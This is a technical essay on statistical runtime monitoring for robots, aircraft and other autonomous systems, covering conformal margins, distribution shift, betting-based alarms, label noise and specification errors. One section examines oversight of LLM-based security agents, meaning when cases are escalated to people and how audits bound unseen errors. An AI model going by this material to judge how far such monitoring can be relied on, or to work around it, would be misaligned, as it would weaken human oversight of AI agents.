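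The guarantee of Sinha and colleagues for a complete system, with a monitor and a fallback, has the same form. If A is the set of recorded faults, the aircraft stays within its limits for the whole run with probability at least

$$1-\delta-\frac{1}{|A|+1}-\mathrm{TV}.$$

Here TV is the distance between the calibration and deployment distributions of the system's true state, estimated state and anomaly score at the first fault. With 99 recorded faults and δ = 0.04, the guarantee is 95 percent if the distance is zero and 85 percent if it is 0.10. Sinha and colleagues say that no tight bound on this distance is possible without further assumptions.

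Designers can remove the part of the distance between calibration and deployment trajectories that they cause themselves. The calibration runs have to use the same controller as the deployed system, with a supervisor that knows the true position and triggers the fallback at the first fault. Calibration uses only the data up to that moment, and until then the run unfolds as it would in service. If the mix of environments also stays the same, the distance is zero. The 900 test runs met both conditions, with weather drawn from the same distribution as in the 100 calibration runs, so their low miss rate is evidence only about that mix of weather.

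### A wider margin for an assumed shift

Designers can also allow for a shift in advance. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, assume that the deployment distribution lies within a given distance ε of the design distribution, the one behind the calibration runs. They measure the distance with an f-divergence,

$$D_f=\int f\!\left(\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}\right)p_0(x)\,dx ,$$

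where p is the density in deployment, p₀ is the density in design, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The choice f(z) = ½|z − 1| gives the total variation distance. For any coverage β on the design distribution, they compute the lowest coverage that a deployment distribution within ε could have. They then choose β high enough for this lowest value to reach 1 − δ.

With total variation the result is simple. Coverage can drop by ε, so the designers aim ε higher and take the score in position

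$$\big\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta+\varepsilon)\big\rceil .$$

If ε is δ or more, this position lies beyond the last score, so the margin is infinite however many runs the designers collect. This is because a share ε of deployment runs could be of a kind that never occurs in the design data, and no calibration score limits the errors on those runs. The number of calibration runs needed for a finite margin rises steeply as ε approaches δ. For δ = 0.05, it is 19 without a shift, 99 at ε = 0.04 and 999 at ε = 0.049.

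Other divergences avoid the infinite margin by ruling out more deployment distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of p/p₀ over deployment runs. If it is at most 0.01, the designers have to raise the quantile from 95 to about 97.5 percent, and if it is at most 0.1, to about 99.7 percent. Raising the quantile this way is always possible with enough data. But the divergence is infinite if deployment can produce runs that have probability zero in the design data, which may well happen in a new environment.

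Zhao and colleagues used total variation in two simulated studies, both with δ = 0.2. In the first, they took a single F-16 flight and added random noise to the altitude at every step, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in design and 3.5 feet in deployment. In the second, a Franka robot arm picks up a cube, shows it to a human inspector at moderate speed and puts it down at a target. The cube starts 1 centimetre further along both axes of the table in deployment than in design.

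| Study | Estimated distance ε | Calibration runs | Position of the margin without correction | Position with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16, direct and indirect methods | 0.142 | 2,000 | 1,601 | 1,885 |
| Robot arm, direct method | 0.051 | 1,500 | 1,201 | 1,278 |
| Robot arm, indirect method | 0.076 | 1,500 | 1,201 | 1,315 |

Each experiment was repeated 50 times, with 100 new test flights or 200 test runs of the arm. For the F-16, the direct method reached 80 percent coverage only with the correction. The indirect method reached 80 percent even without the correction, because it was already conservative enough to absorb the shift. The indirect method also exceeded 80 percent on the arm.

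These results confirm that the correction works when the shift is no larger than ε. They can't show that a real arm's shift would be that small, since "deployment" was a second setting of the same simulator. The researchers also left out all runs in which the arm failed to complete the placement, so a shift that made it drop more cubes would not have appeared in the results. The results also depend on the choice of δ = 0.2, because at δ = 0.05, the level of the original F-16 monitor, the margin would have been infinite for all three distances in the table.

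### Where the allowed distance comes from

Zhao and colleagues estimated ε for the arm by scoring 800 design runs and 800 deployment runs, smoothing both sets of scores into density curves and measuring the difference between the curves. They used this estimate to validate their method, and they suggest that in practice ε can be a "tuning parameter", as similar bounds are in robust control.

The estimate would be pointless in a real deployment, because anyone with 800 deployment runs can calibrate on them directly, taking the 641st smallest score as the margin, and then doesn't need ε. The estimate is also not an upper bound. With 800 runs, the observed share of scores below a threshold can be off by about 5 percentage points, at 95 percent confidence for all thresholds at once. That error is almost as large as the smallest ε in the table.

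Designers can sometimes calculate ε from what they know about the change. The arm's cube starts in a square with sides of 20 centimetres, and in deployment the square shifts by 1 centimetre along each axis. The two squares share (19/20)², or 90.25 percent, of their area, so the distance between the distributions of starting points is 0.0975. If nothing else changes, the distance between the score distributions is at most 0.0975 too, by the data processing inequality (leaving aside the runs that the researchers excluded). This bound is larger than both estimates for the arm, but it doesn't require any deployment runs. Engineers could also calculate a bound for wind if they have weather records for the place of use, but they can't for simulator error, because they don't know how the simulator is wrong.

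The calculation can also give a limit too large to be useful. In the F-16 study, the noise changes at each of 106 steps, and the noise level is much easier to infer from a long record than from a single score. From the two noise levels, I calculate a distance of about 0.74 between whole trajectories, compared with 0.142 for the scores.

 With δ = 0.2, a designer who had to allow for 0.74 would get an infinite margin.

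An engineer who can't justify any value of ε can still report how much shift the monitor tolerates. With 200 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, setting the margin at the 196th score instead of the 191st allows for a distance of about 0.025. Reporting this tolerance is more informative than the usual practice of implicitly assuming that ε is zero.

### Betting against a certificate during the run

A monitor can look for signs of shift between the held-out trajectories and deployment while the system runs, instead of assuming a limit on that shift. ModelPlex checks each step against the model, which works when a single step can contradict it. In a random system, one unlikely step doesn't contradict the model, so the monitor has to accumulate evidence over many steps.

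*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) does this for a common kind of proof about random systems. A supermartingale certificate is a function of the state whose expected value, according to the model, falls by at least a stated amount at every step. A proof uses this condition on single steps to derive a guarantee for the whole run, for example that a robot will reach its target.

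Their example is a robot that starts at a distance of 10 from its target. At each step it moves forward by 0.01 with probability 3/4 or slips back by 0.01 with probability 1/4. The certificate is the distance itself, which falls by 0.005 per step on average. But between distances 7 and 3, the real ground may slope, which makes slips more likely. If the slip probability rises to 0.35 on the steepest part, the distance falls by an average of only 0.003 per step there, and the certificate's condition no longer holds.

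The monitor gives each slip a score of +3/4 and each forward step a score of −1/4, so the expected score is zero when the slip probability is 1/4. It bets on these scores, starting with a wealth of 1 and choosing a stake λ between 0 and 1 before each step. After the step, it multiplies its wealth by 1 + λW, where W is the score. With a stake of 0.4, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.3 and a forward step by 0.9. While the certificate is valid, no choice of stakes can make the wealth grow on average.

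The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05. Ville's inequality limits false alarms:

$$P(\text{wealth ever reaches }1/\delta)\le\delta .$$

To see why, suppose the monitor stops betting once its wealth reaches 20. Its expected wealth is still at most 1. If it reaches 20 with probability p, its expected wealth is at least 20p, so p is at most 1/20. This limit covers the entire run, however long, so the monitor can check its wealth after every step. With a slip probability of 0.35 and a stake of 0.4, its wealth typically reaches 20 after about 130 steps.

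The strength of a violation isn't known in advance, so a monitor bases its stakes on past scores. Giacobbe and colleagues compared three ways of weighting those scores: all equally, recent ones more, or those from nearby states more. The table shows how many runs out of 50 raised an alarm for simulated systems that the researchers had changed after certification. If at least half of the runs raised an alarm, the median delay, measured in observations, follows in brackets.

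| Change to the system | Share of observations that violate the condition | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8 percent heating loss | 25 percent | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, 12 percent heating loss | 38 percent | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 5.5 percent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11 percent | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
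| Linear controller, 5 percent weaker | 100 percent | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Linear controller, 20 percent weaker | 100 percent | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

In the building example, the condition fails in some states but holds on average along the run. A monitor that pools all its scores therefore misses the failures, while one that tracks where its past bets won and lost can bet only in the states where the condition fails. In tests on 16 learned controllers with neural certificates under changed dynamics, weighting by nearby states led to alarms in 43 percent of runs, compared with about 11 percent for the other two methods.

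### Why silence is weak evidence

When the controller was weakened by 5 percent, the certificate's condition failed at every step, but all three monitors failed to raise an alarm in most runs. Ville's inequality limits false alarms but not missed ones. Giacobbe and colleagues prove that an alarm becomes likely if a violation lasts long enough, but the time this takes grows with the inverse square of the expected score, so a violation with half the expected score needs four times as many observations.

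A monitor's silence is stronger evidence against a violation the more often the monitor would have detected that violation. With the controller weakened by 5 percent, the monitor with equal weights was silent in 62 percent of runs, compared with at least 95 percent on a system with a valid certificate. An observer who gave such a weakening a 50 percent probability before a silent run should still give it almost 40 percent afterward. For the tanks with a burst probability of 0.35, silence is no evidence that the change is absent, since none of the monitors ever detected it.

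The absence of an alarm is also evidence only about the states that the system has visited. The robot takes about 600 steps to get from distance 10 to distance 7, and until then the monitor can't have detected anything about the slope.

An alarm shows that the proof no longer applies, much like the verdict "rejected" in the rover example. It doesn't mean that the robot will fail. With a slip probability of 0.35, the robot still moves forward on average and will reach its target, but later than the certificate implies.

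### Certifying a margin from the current run

Trakas and colleagues use the same kind of bet but start from the hypothesis that a margin is too small. The robot may use that margin only after the evidence refutes the hypothesis. Until then it keeps to the largest margin, which the researchers assume is safe. In the earlier illustration with a 10 percent risk, refuting the hypothesis took 62 clean steps in a row. A weak test therefore slows the robot rather than leaving it unprotected, as a weak alarm would.

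The method needs no calibration set, and it still works when the margin and the behaviour affect each other, because every bet concerns the risk at the next step given everything so far. But a certificate covers only some earlier step, and the risk can rise afterwards. In a test on synthetic stock prices, one margin received its certificate on day 725, and its risk later rose above the 5 percent level again.

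To use a certificate, the robot needs a limit on how much the risk can have risen since the test. In one maze setting, the robot tests for a risk of 25 percent and may act at a risk of up to 30 percent, which leaves a buffer of 5 percentage points. Suppose the risk can rise by at most 2 points per metre between two positions, and nothing else changes. The certificate is then usable within 2.5 metres of every position the robot passed through during the test. Beyond that, the robot has to go back to using the largest margin or use a newer certificate.

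The table shows results for this setting, averaged over 200 simulated runs per method. The two versions of the certified method differ only in how tightly they limit the rise in risk. The two conformal baselines adjust the margin after each step so that the long-run share of excesses matches the target.

| Method | Average margin, as a share of the largest | Steps that violate the safety condition | Runs in which the risk ever exceeded 30 percent |
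|---|---|---|---|
| Largest margin throughout | 100 percent | 0.0 percent | 0 percent |
| Certified, general limits | 97 percent | 0.1 percent | 0 percent |
| Certified, tightest limits | 52 percent | 7.4 percent | 0 percent |
| Quantile tracking | 50 percent | 8.0 percent | 65.5 percent |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 22 percent | 15.8 percent | 99.5 percent |

Quantile tracking and the tightest certified version have almost the same average margin and violation rate. Their violations occur at different times because quantile tracking offsets high risk at some moments with low risk at others. The certified version finished the maze in 51.3 seconds and quantile tracking in 51.2, while using the largest margin took 54.4.

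This gain depends on knowledge the researchers had because they built the simulation. The tightest limits use the exact shapes of the walls and cones and a bound on how fast the distribution of disturbances can change. With general limits, the robot saved almost no time. When the researchers tightened the limits further than they could justify, performance improved again, but the guarantee may no longer apply. The method replaces an assumed distance between design and deployment with an assumed limit on change during a run, which is easier to defend for a robot in a known building than for a car in traffic.

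### Trajectories from the field

Direct evidence comes from runs of the real system in its real surroundings, with the controller and monitor that the operator will use. The tester applies the unchanged margin to these runs and counts the failures. In the elevator example, where coverage in service is 85 percent, the test from the section on sample size raises an alarm at ten failures in 100 flights. A hundred real flights would trigger the alarm with a probability of about 94 percent, but no number of simulated flights would reveal the fault. To get an upper confidence bound on the failure rate that is below δ, the operator needs several hundred real flights, as before.

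When a monitor stops an aircraft in the field, nobody learns whether the flight would have violated the specification. Sinha and colleagues could find out only because they could simulate the same run without the fallback. Cleared runs continue to the end, so field data gives a direct estimate of how often they violate the specification, but not of how many alarms were false. To count false alarms, the operator can let the monitor record its verdicts without acting on them. Up to the first alarm, the system behaves as it would with an active monitor. After that, something else, such as a human pilot, has to keep it safe.

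The same question arises before the first deployment, when there are no field runs yet. The supervisor that Sinha and colleagues describe can be used to collect the first data. On a test runway with an accurate positioning system, the aircraft can run under its final controller while the supervisor triggers the fallback at every fault. By their theorem, the aircraft stays within its limits during these runs if the other assumptions about the controller hold. The data covers only the conditions on that runway, so an airport with different markings or weather needs its own trials.

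Wear and changing seasons also make field data out of date, and a betting test can keep checking it. Suppose the operator scores every completed flight and wants an alarm if coverage has fallen below 95 percent. With a suitable stake, the test's wealth is multiplied by 2.9 after each flight beyond the margin and by 0.9 after each flight within it. At exactly 95 percent coverage, the average factor is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1, as Ville's inequality requires. If coverage falls to 85 percent, the wealth typically reaches an alarm threshold of 20 after about 43 flights. A fall to 93 percent takes about 800 flights to detect, even with the best possible stake.

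## Whether the recorded outcome is the true one

Every held-out check compares the monitor's verdict with a recorded outcome, which can be wrong. In a simulator, the outcome comes from the full state, which is exact for the simulated world. On a real machine, it comes from sensors, human observers, or another model that labels the recording. All of these make mistakes, so a tester's count of missed violations reflects errors in the record as well as errors by the monitor.

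### How wrong labels change the count

Suppose a designer correctly claims that 1 percent of cleared runs violate the specification. A tester examines 10,000 cleared runs, of which 100 are violations, using labels that are wrong 2 percent of the time in either direction. The tester correctly counts 98 of the 100 violations but also counts 198 of the 9,900 satisfying runs as violations. The total is 296 violations, or about 3 percent, and two thirds of them are false. With these labels, even a perfect monitor would appear to miss violations on 2 percent of cleared runs. A tester can rule out a rate above 1 percent by recording no violations in 299 cleared runs, but a perfect monitor would have only about a 0.2 percent chance of passing that test.

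If the label error rate e is known and the same in both directions, the tester can correct for it. With q as the recorded violation rate, the true rate is

$$p=\frac{q-e}{1-2e}.$$

For q = 2.96 percent and e = 2 percent, this gives a true rate of 1 percent. But the result is sensitive to e. With the same q, the true rate would be about 1.5 percent if e were 1.5 percent, and about 0.5 percent if e were 2.5 percent.

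Label errors often go mostly in one direction. A contact sensor that misses light collisions causes violations to go unrecorded but doesn't produce false ones. If it missed all 100 violations in the example, only 1 percent of the labels would be wrong, but the tester would record a violation rate of zero. When only the total share of wrong labels is known, the true rate can differ from the recorded rate by up to that share. If the recorded rate is 1 percent and up to 2 percent of the labels are wrong, the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 3 percent, and adding more runs doesn't narrow that range.

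Labels are also likely to be less accurate on the runs that matter most, the violations that the monitor missed. The monitor classified these runs as safe, and a person or model that labels them from the same camera images may well make the same mistake. The label error rate could average 2 percent over all runs and still be 50 percent on these.

### Wrong labels in the calibration set

Label errors also affect the margin. In the elevator example's simulator, the forecast errors had a standard deviation of 10 metres and the margin was 16.4 metres. If the altimeter that records the outcome adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 metres, the recorded forecast errors have a standard deviation of 11.2 metres and the margin grows to 18.4 metres. True coverage is then 96.7 percent, but a held-out test with the same altimeter shows 95 percent. This kind of error makes the monitor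 too cautious. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) reports the same effect in experiments, where noisy calibration labels made the intervals too wide and raised coverage above its target. Correcting for the noise brought coverage back to the target when the researchers knew the noise level. Overestimating the noise made the intervals too narrow.

A constant error is more dangerous. If the altimeter always reads 6 metres too high and the forecaster learned from its readings, the forecasts are also 6 metres too high. The two errors cancel in the recorded scores, so the margin stays at 16.4 metres. True coverage falls to 85 percent, as it did with the slow elevators, but any test that relies on this altimeter will show 95 percent.

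*Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) cites a theorem on when coverage of the recorded labels carries over to the true ones. The true scores must fall within the chosen margin at least as often as the recorded scores do. The random altimeter error meets this condition and the constant one does not, but the recorded scores alone are not enough to tell which case applies.

For labels that are categories, *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) gives a correction that assumes a known share ε of the labels has been replaced by categories picked at random. A random category falls inside a prediction set in proportion to the set's size. The corrected coverage is therefore

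$$\frac{\text{recorded coverage}-\varepsilon\times\text{average share of categories in the set}}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

With four categories, prediction sets averaging 1.2 categories, ε = 0.1 and recorded coverage of 88 percent, the corrected coverage is (0.88 − 0.03)/0.9, or 94.4 percent. Designers can also repair the labels. In *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026), an automatic method reduced the share of wrong labels in a real dataset from 4.6 percent to below 0.9 percent, and the prediction sets became smaller at all four calibration sizes tested.

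### Certifying robustness from images

Two studies from May 2026 deal with monitors whose only input is images. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) certifies a lower bound on robustness. Its formulas concern the recent past, such as "the space in front has been clear for the last 16 steps", so the monitor doesn't need to forecast. But it uses a neural network to estimate distances and speeds from the images, and these estimates have some error.

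Operators may want to change the specification after calibration, so the network predicts the robustness of 70 building blocks that they can combine freely with "and" and "or". Each block combines one of seven basic conditions with "always" or "eventually" over one of five window lengths. The score of a calibration episode is the largest scaled overestimate of any block, much like the single score for a whole run in the survey by Lindemann and colleagues. The usual quantile of these scores gives a margin for every block at once.

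Suppose the network predicts 0.9 for clearance in front and 0.5 for clearance on the left, and both margins are 0.4. The lower bounds are then 0.5 and 0.1. The robustness of "front and left" is the smaller of the two true values, so it is at least 0.1, and the robustness of "front or left" is the larger, so it is at least 0.5. If every true value is at or above its lower bound, any combination of minima and maxima of the true values is at or above the same combination of the lower bounds. One calibration pass therefore covers the whole family of formulas, and the designers don't have to divide the failure probability among them.

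The published results don't test this joint guarantee. For each formula, the researchers recomputed the margin from only the blocks that the formula uses. This requires no new data and gives a narrower margin, but the resulting guarantee holds only for that formula.

Hoxha and colleagues offer two guarantees, both with a probability of at least 90 percent in their experiments:

- The *episode-wide* guarantee says that the bound holds at every moment of a new episode. The calibration score is the largest error at any time in the episode.
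- The *random-time* guarantee says that the bound holds at one moment picked at random from a new episode. The calibration score is the error at one random moment.

If every episode has 88 steps, a monitor could be wrong at 8 steps in each one and still meet the random-time guarantee, since 8/88 is about 9 percent. It would fail the episode-wide guarantee in every episode. The random-time guarantee is therefore easy to overestimate for a requirement such as "never hit a pedestrian", where an error at one step can be enough for a collision.

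The researchers tested both guarantees on a simulated robot that crosses a junction while three pedestrians approach. The monitor saw small overhead images, some with fog or noise. They used 5,000 episodes for training, 1,000 for calibration and 500 for testing, and took the true outcomes from the simulator's full state. They also used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains recorded real traffic, with 1,066 scenarios for calibration and 567 for testing. The table shows results for "always" requirements. The last three concern conditions the researchers class as safety-critical and label s, τ and h.

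| Requirement | Moments that satisfy it | Certified, random-time | Correct among those certified | Certified, episode-wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, front, 4 steps | 100 percent | 96.7 percent | 99.9 percent | 49.8 percent |
| Crossing, front, 16 steps | 100 percent | 87.4 percent | 99.7 percent | 36.5 percent |
| Crossing, front and left, 4 steps | 98 percent | 76.1 percent | 99.8 percent | 8.1 percent |
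| Waymo, front, 4 steps | 100 percent | 96.9 percent | 100 percent | 64.1 percent |
| Waymo, s, 4 steps | 96 percent | 85.0 percent | 98.5 percent | 52.0 percent |
| Waymo, τ, 4 steps | 62 percent | 32.6 percent | 91.4 percent | 4.3 percent |
| Waymo, h, 4 steps | 40 percent | 21.2 percent | 94.3 percent | 3.6 percent |

Coverage stayed above 90 percent for every formula. But as with the F-16 monitor, coverage doesn't limit errors among certified moments. For condition s, 98.5 percent of the certified moments were safe, yet the monitor certified 31.9 percent of the unsafe ones. Under the episode-wide guarantee, the monitor certified no unsafe moments, but for τ it certified only 4.3 percent of moments, although 62 percent were safe.

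A second design predicts only the seven current values at each step and rebuilds the history from them. Its margin has to cover the worst error in the whole window, so over 16 steps at the crossing it certified 60 percent of moments instead of 87 percent. Under the episode-wide guarantee, it certified 75 percent on the front requirement over 4 steps in the Waymo data, compared with 64 percent for the 70-block design. A baseline that divides the failure probability among all the steps and conditions needed a margin of 6.68 for the 16-step requirement at the crossing, compared with 0.56 for the 70-block monitor.

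The Waymo test is less of a real-world check than it sounds, because its "images" are overhead drawings that the researchers made from the dataset's recorded positions, which also serve as the true values. If the record places a pedestrian a metre too far away, so does the drawing, and the test can't reveal the error. A test with camera images and separately surveyed positions would reveal it.

### Measuring agreement with a state-based monitor

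*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines conditions by comparing image embeddings instead of estimating physical quantities. A pretrained network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes. The engineer supplies a reference picture, for example of a gripper holding an object. The condition "the gripper is holding the object" counts as true whenever the distance between the current embedding and the reference picture's embedding is at most a threshold ε. The usual temporal operators combine such conditions.

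Closeness between embeddings is not guaranteed to match the intended concept, so Kapoor and colleagues compare their monitor with one that reads the state. The table gives the share of frames on which the two monitors agree when ε is set to balance false detections against missed ones.

| Condition | Source of the truth | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car is at its goal | Simulator state | 98.6 percent |
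| Simulated car is near the obstacle | Simulator state | 96.5 percent |
| Simulated arm has grasped the object | Simulator rewards and state | 97.3 percent |
| Simulated arm has placed the object | Simulator rewards and state | 91.4 percent |
| Real arm, phases of five tasks | Gripper readings or manual annotation | 94.0 percent on average (86.2 to 97.7) |
| Real arm is holding an object | Gripper readings | 70.1 percent |
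| Real arm has released an object | Gripper readings | 16.3 percent |

High agreement is easy to reach when a condition is rarely true. The monitor detected 83 percent of the frames in which the car was at its goal, and 87 percent of its detections were correct. Together with the agreement rate, these figures imply that the car was at its goal in only about 5 percent of frames. A monitor that always output "not at the goal" would therefore have been correct in about 95 percent of frames.

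The last row shows the opposite problem: the monitor found every frame after a release, but only 16 percent of its detections were right, so it must have reported a release in almost every frame. Kapoor and colleagues explain that an open gripper looks much the same before a grasp as after a release. Even so, they report that the monitor got the order "hold, then release" right in every test episode. They had selected only episodes in which a hold and a release occurred in that order, so a monitor that reports a release nearly all the time would pass this check.

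For the real arm, the ground truth is an approximation. The arm counts as holding an object when its gripper reading, which measures how far the gripper has closed, exceeds 0.5. A gripper that closes on nothing is therefore labeled "holding", and an image-based monitor that correctly detects an empty gripper is marked wrong. The vision-language model used for comparison agreed with the ground truth on 56.7 percent of frames in the five tasks, but it was a small model from 2024, so the result is little evidence of how current models would perform.

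Kapoor and colleagues also offer a conformal threshold. From each calibration run, they take the largest distance among the frames in which the condition truly holds, and set ε at the usual quantile of these distances. With a probability of at least 90 percent, the monitor then detects every true frame of a new run. The guarantee is valid, but their tests report detection rates per frame, not the share of runs in which every true frame is detected. The threshold also helps with only half of the specifications. Detecting every approach prevents missed violations of "never go near the obstacle", but a looser threshold makes missed violations of "eventually reach the goal" more likely, because the monitor can more easily count the goal as reached when it wasn't.

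A certified bound and a measured agreement rate both assume that the ground truth was recorded correctly, but they support different claims. The bound of Hoxha and colleagues applies to a new episode before anyone knows its outcome, as long as the episode is exchangeable with the calibration episodes. An agreement rate describes only the frames in the test. To extend it to new runs, the tester has to count independent runs and apply the exact binomial bound. The simulated arm's monitor got the order of grasping and placing right in all 24 test runs, which supports a success rate of at least 88 percent. It got the order right in four of the five real-arm tasks, which supports a rate of at least 34 percent.

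### Agents whose steps nobody can check in time

The correct answer for a step is often unavailable while an agent built on a language model is working. For example, an agent that triages network alerts may label traffic as a particular attack and act on that label within seconds, but an analyst may not confirm or correct the label until days later, if at all.

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) distinguishes two events in agents that use a conformal method to produce a set of candidate labels at each step. *Trajectory miscoverage* occurs when at least one of these sets omits the true label. Calibration limits its probability, but nobody can observe it without the true labels. *Escalation*, which an operator can always observe, occurs when the agent hands a case to a person, for example whenever a set doesn't contain exactly one label.

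Miscoverage and escalation can each occur without the other. If the traffic is a probe and the prediction set is "denial of service or probe", the step is covered but the agent escalates. If the set for the same traffic contains only "denial of service", the step is miscovered and the agent carries on. So a low escalation rate is not evidence of low miscoverage, and a security team can't use a guarantee on miscoverage to work out how many cases it will have to review.

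In Li's experiment, a language model first assigns network traffic to one of five categories, then picks one of four variants of the attack. Li tested six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on two datasets each, for a total of 12 configurations. Each step is allowed a 5 percent failure probability, so at least 90 percent of trajectories should be covered. Average coverage was 92.7 percent, and the lowest was 89.4 percent, a shortfall that Li attributes to the finite calibration set. In each dataset, all the test traffic belonged to one attack category, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent treats harmless traffic.

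Li doesn't report an escalation rate, but readers can estimate it from the set sizes. Fewer than 0.1 percent of sets contained more than one label. At the first step, about 3.6 percent of sets were empty, and about 4.1 percent omitted the true category. An operator who escalated every empty set would have caught most of the misses without knowing any true labels. That depends on these models being almost always right when they are confident, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

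An earlier version of the experiment shows how labels alone can produce a finding. A fixed rule determined the second label from the first, so a trajectory that failed at one step also failed at the other. Li measured an average correlation of 0.78 between failures at the two steps and at first attributed it to the models. With separately labelled attack variants, the correlation fell to 0.30 on average and to almost zero on one dataset.

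Collecting enough true labels is also expensive. Li audited the trajectories directly, which requires the true labels of both steps for the same traffic. With 397 audited cases for one dataset and 109 for the other, the upper bound on miscoverage averaged 12.4 percent, worse than the 10 percent that the theorem gives without an audit. With 3,500 and 1,376 cases, it averaged 8.6 percent.

When Li calibrated the first step on one dataset and ran it on the other, miscoverage rose to 100 percent for all six models in both directions. Two models still ranked the right category first in 77 to 78 percent of cases, but never with enough confidence to pass the threshold set on the calibration dataset. Between 96 and 100 percent of the sets were empty, which an operator would have noticed at once, but in the worst case about 4 percent contained only wrong categories.

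### Whether the formula states what people wanted

Even with perfect measurements, the recorded outcome is only the truth value of a formula, which may not express the intended rule. In *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025), a regulator writes rules in signal temporal logic and uses them to score recorded runs of a controller without seeing inside it. One rule for a racing game is that once the car starts a sharp turn, it must not accelerate until the turn has levelled out. The formula applies when the turn rate exceeds 1. Turns in one direction have a negative rate, so unless the software records the rate without its sign, the formula allows the car to accelerate through sharp turns in that direction. The controller satisfied this rule in 87 of 100 runs before retraining and in 95 afterwards. More runs wouldn't expose the omission, because they would be scored with the same formula.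 Sakano and colleagues list ambiguous translation from prose to formulas as a limitation of their approach.

Atasever and colleagues' video-based system filters generated formulas by checking them on successful runs held out from fitting. For a four-legged robot, they used 50 runs of an expert controller at speeds from 0.5 to 1.6 metres per second. A formula passed if its robustness was non-negative in at least about 95 percent of recorded steps. All six formulas that Gemini 3.1 generated passed. The robot trained on these six and two added formulas matched the commanded speed in every trial from 0.5 to 1.3 metres per second, but in only 25 percent of trials at 0.3, 40 percent at 1.6 and none at 1.9 or above.

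One of the added formulas, which the researchers wrote themselves, sets a lax requirement. The robot's speed must stay within 0.55 metres per second of the command when walking and within 0.60 when trotting. The expert easily meets this, but so does a robot that stands still when told to walk at 0.3 metres per second. The evaluation was stricter, requiring the average speed to be within 15 percent of the command. The reward still rises as the speed gets closer to the command, so the loose limit may not fully explain the failures.

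The filter can also reject sensible formulas. It removed from GPT-5.6's formulas the requirement that each foot keep touching down, although a trotting robot's feet do this. A similar requirement for two of the feet passed among Gemini's formulas, which used different numerical settings. The filter therefore probably rejected the requirement because of how the software measured a touchdown, or how much time it allowed before the next one.

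As the falling peg example showed, a formula can pass the filter without rejecting bad behaviour. We also can't tell from successful demonstrations which of their shared features people want and which are incidental. If every demonstrator happens to put a cup down with its handle to the right, the formula "the handle points right" passes the filter, and a monitor that uses it will flag harmless runs.

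People can also disagree about what success means. In the peg task, the benchmark's own check accepts an upright peg that the gripper is still holding, but the formula from the video requires the robot to let go. The same run can therefore pass the check and violate the formula without any measurement error.

### Settling disputes over labels

If two parties disagree about a count of violations, they can settle it by remeasuring some of the runs with a more accurate method. The people remeasuring shouldn't know the monitor's verdict or the original label. In the example with 10,000 cleared runs, rechecking the 296 recorded violations would remove the 198 false ones. But rechecking only recorded violations can only lower the count, so the tester also needs to check a random sample of the other 9,704 runs. If the sample has 2,995 runs and all are correctly labelled, the rate of hidden violations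 among the 9,704 is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence.

The second measurement must have different sources of error from the first. Two observers watching the same video can make the same mistake, but a surveyed position or a force sensor doesn't depend on the camera. Engineers can also stage violations, such as a light touch against an obstacle, and count how many the labelling process catches. If it catches all of 59 independent staged violations, they can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 5 percent of violations of that kind.

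To resolve a dispute about the formula, the parties can construct runs on which the competing formulas give different results, such as a sharp turn in the other direction, a peg that the gripper still holds, or a robot that stands still when told to walk slowly. The people responsible for the requirement then decide which of these runs are acceptable, preferably before anyone uses the requirement to train or test a monitor. Better sensors would not resolve the dispute, because they would only evaluate the same formula more accurately.
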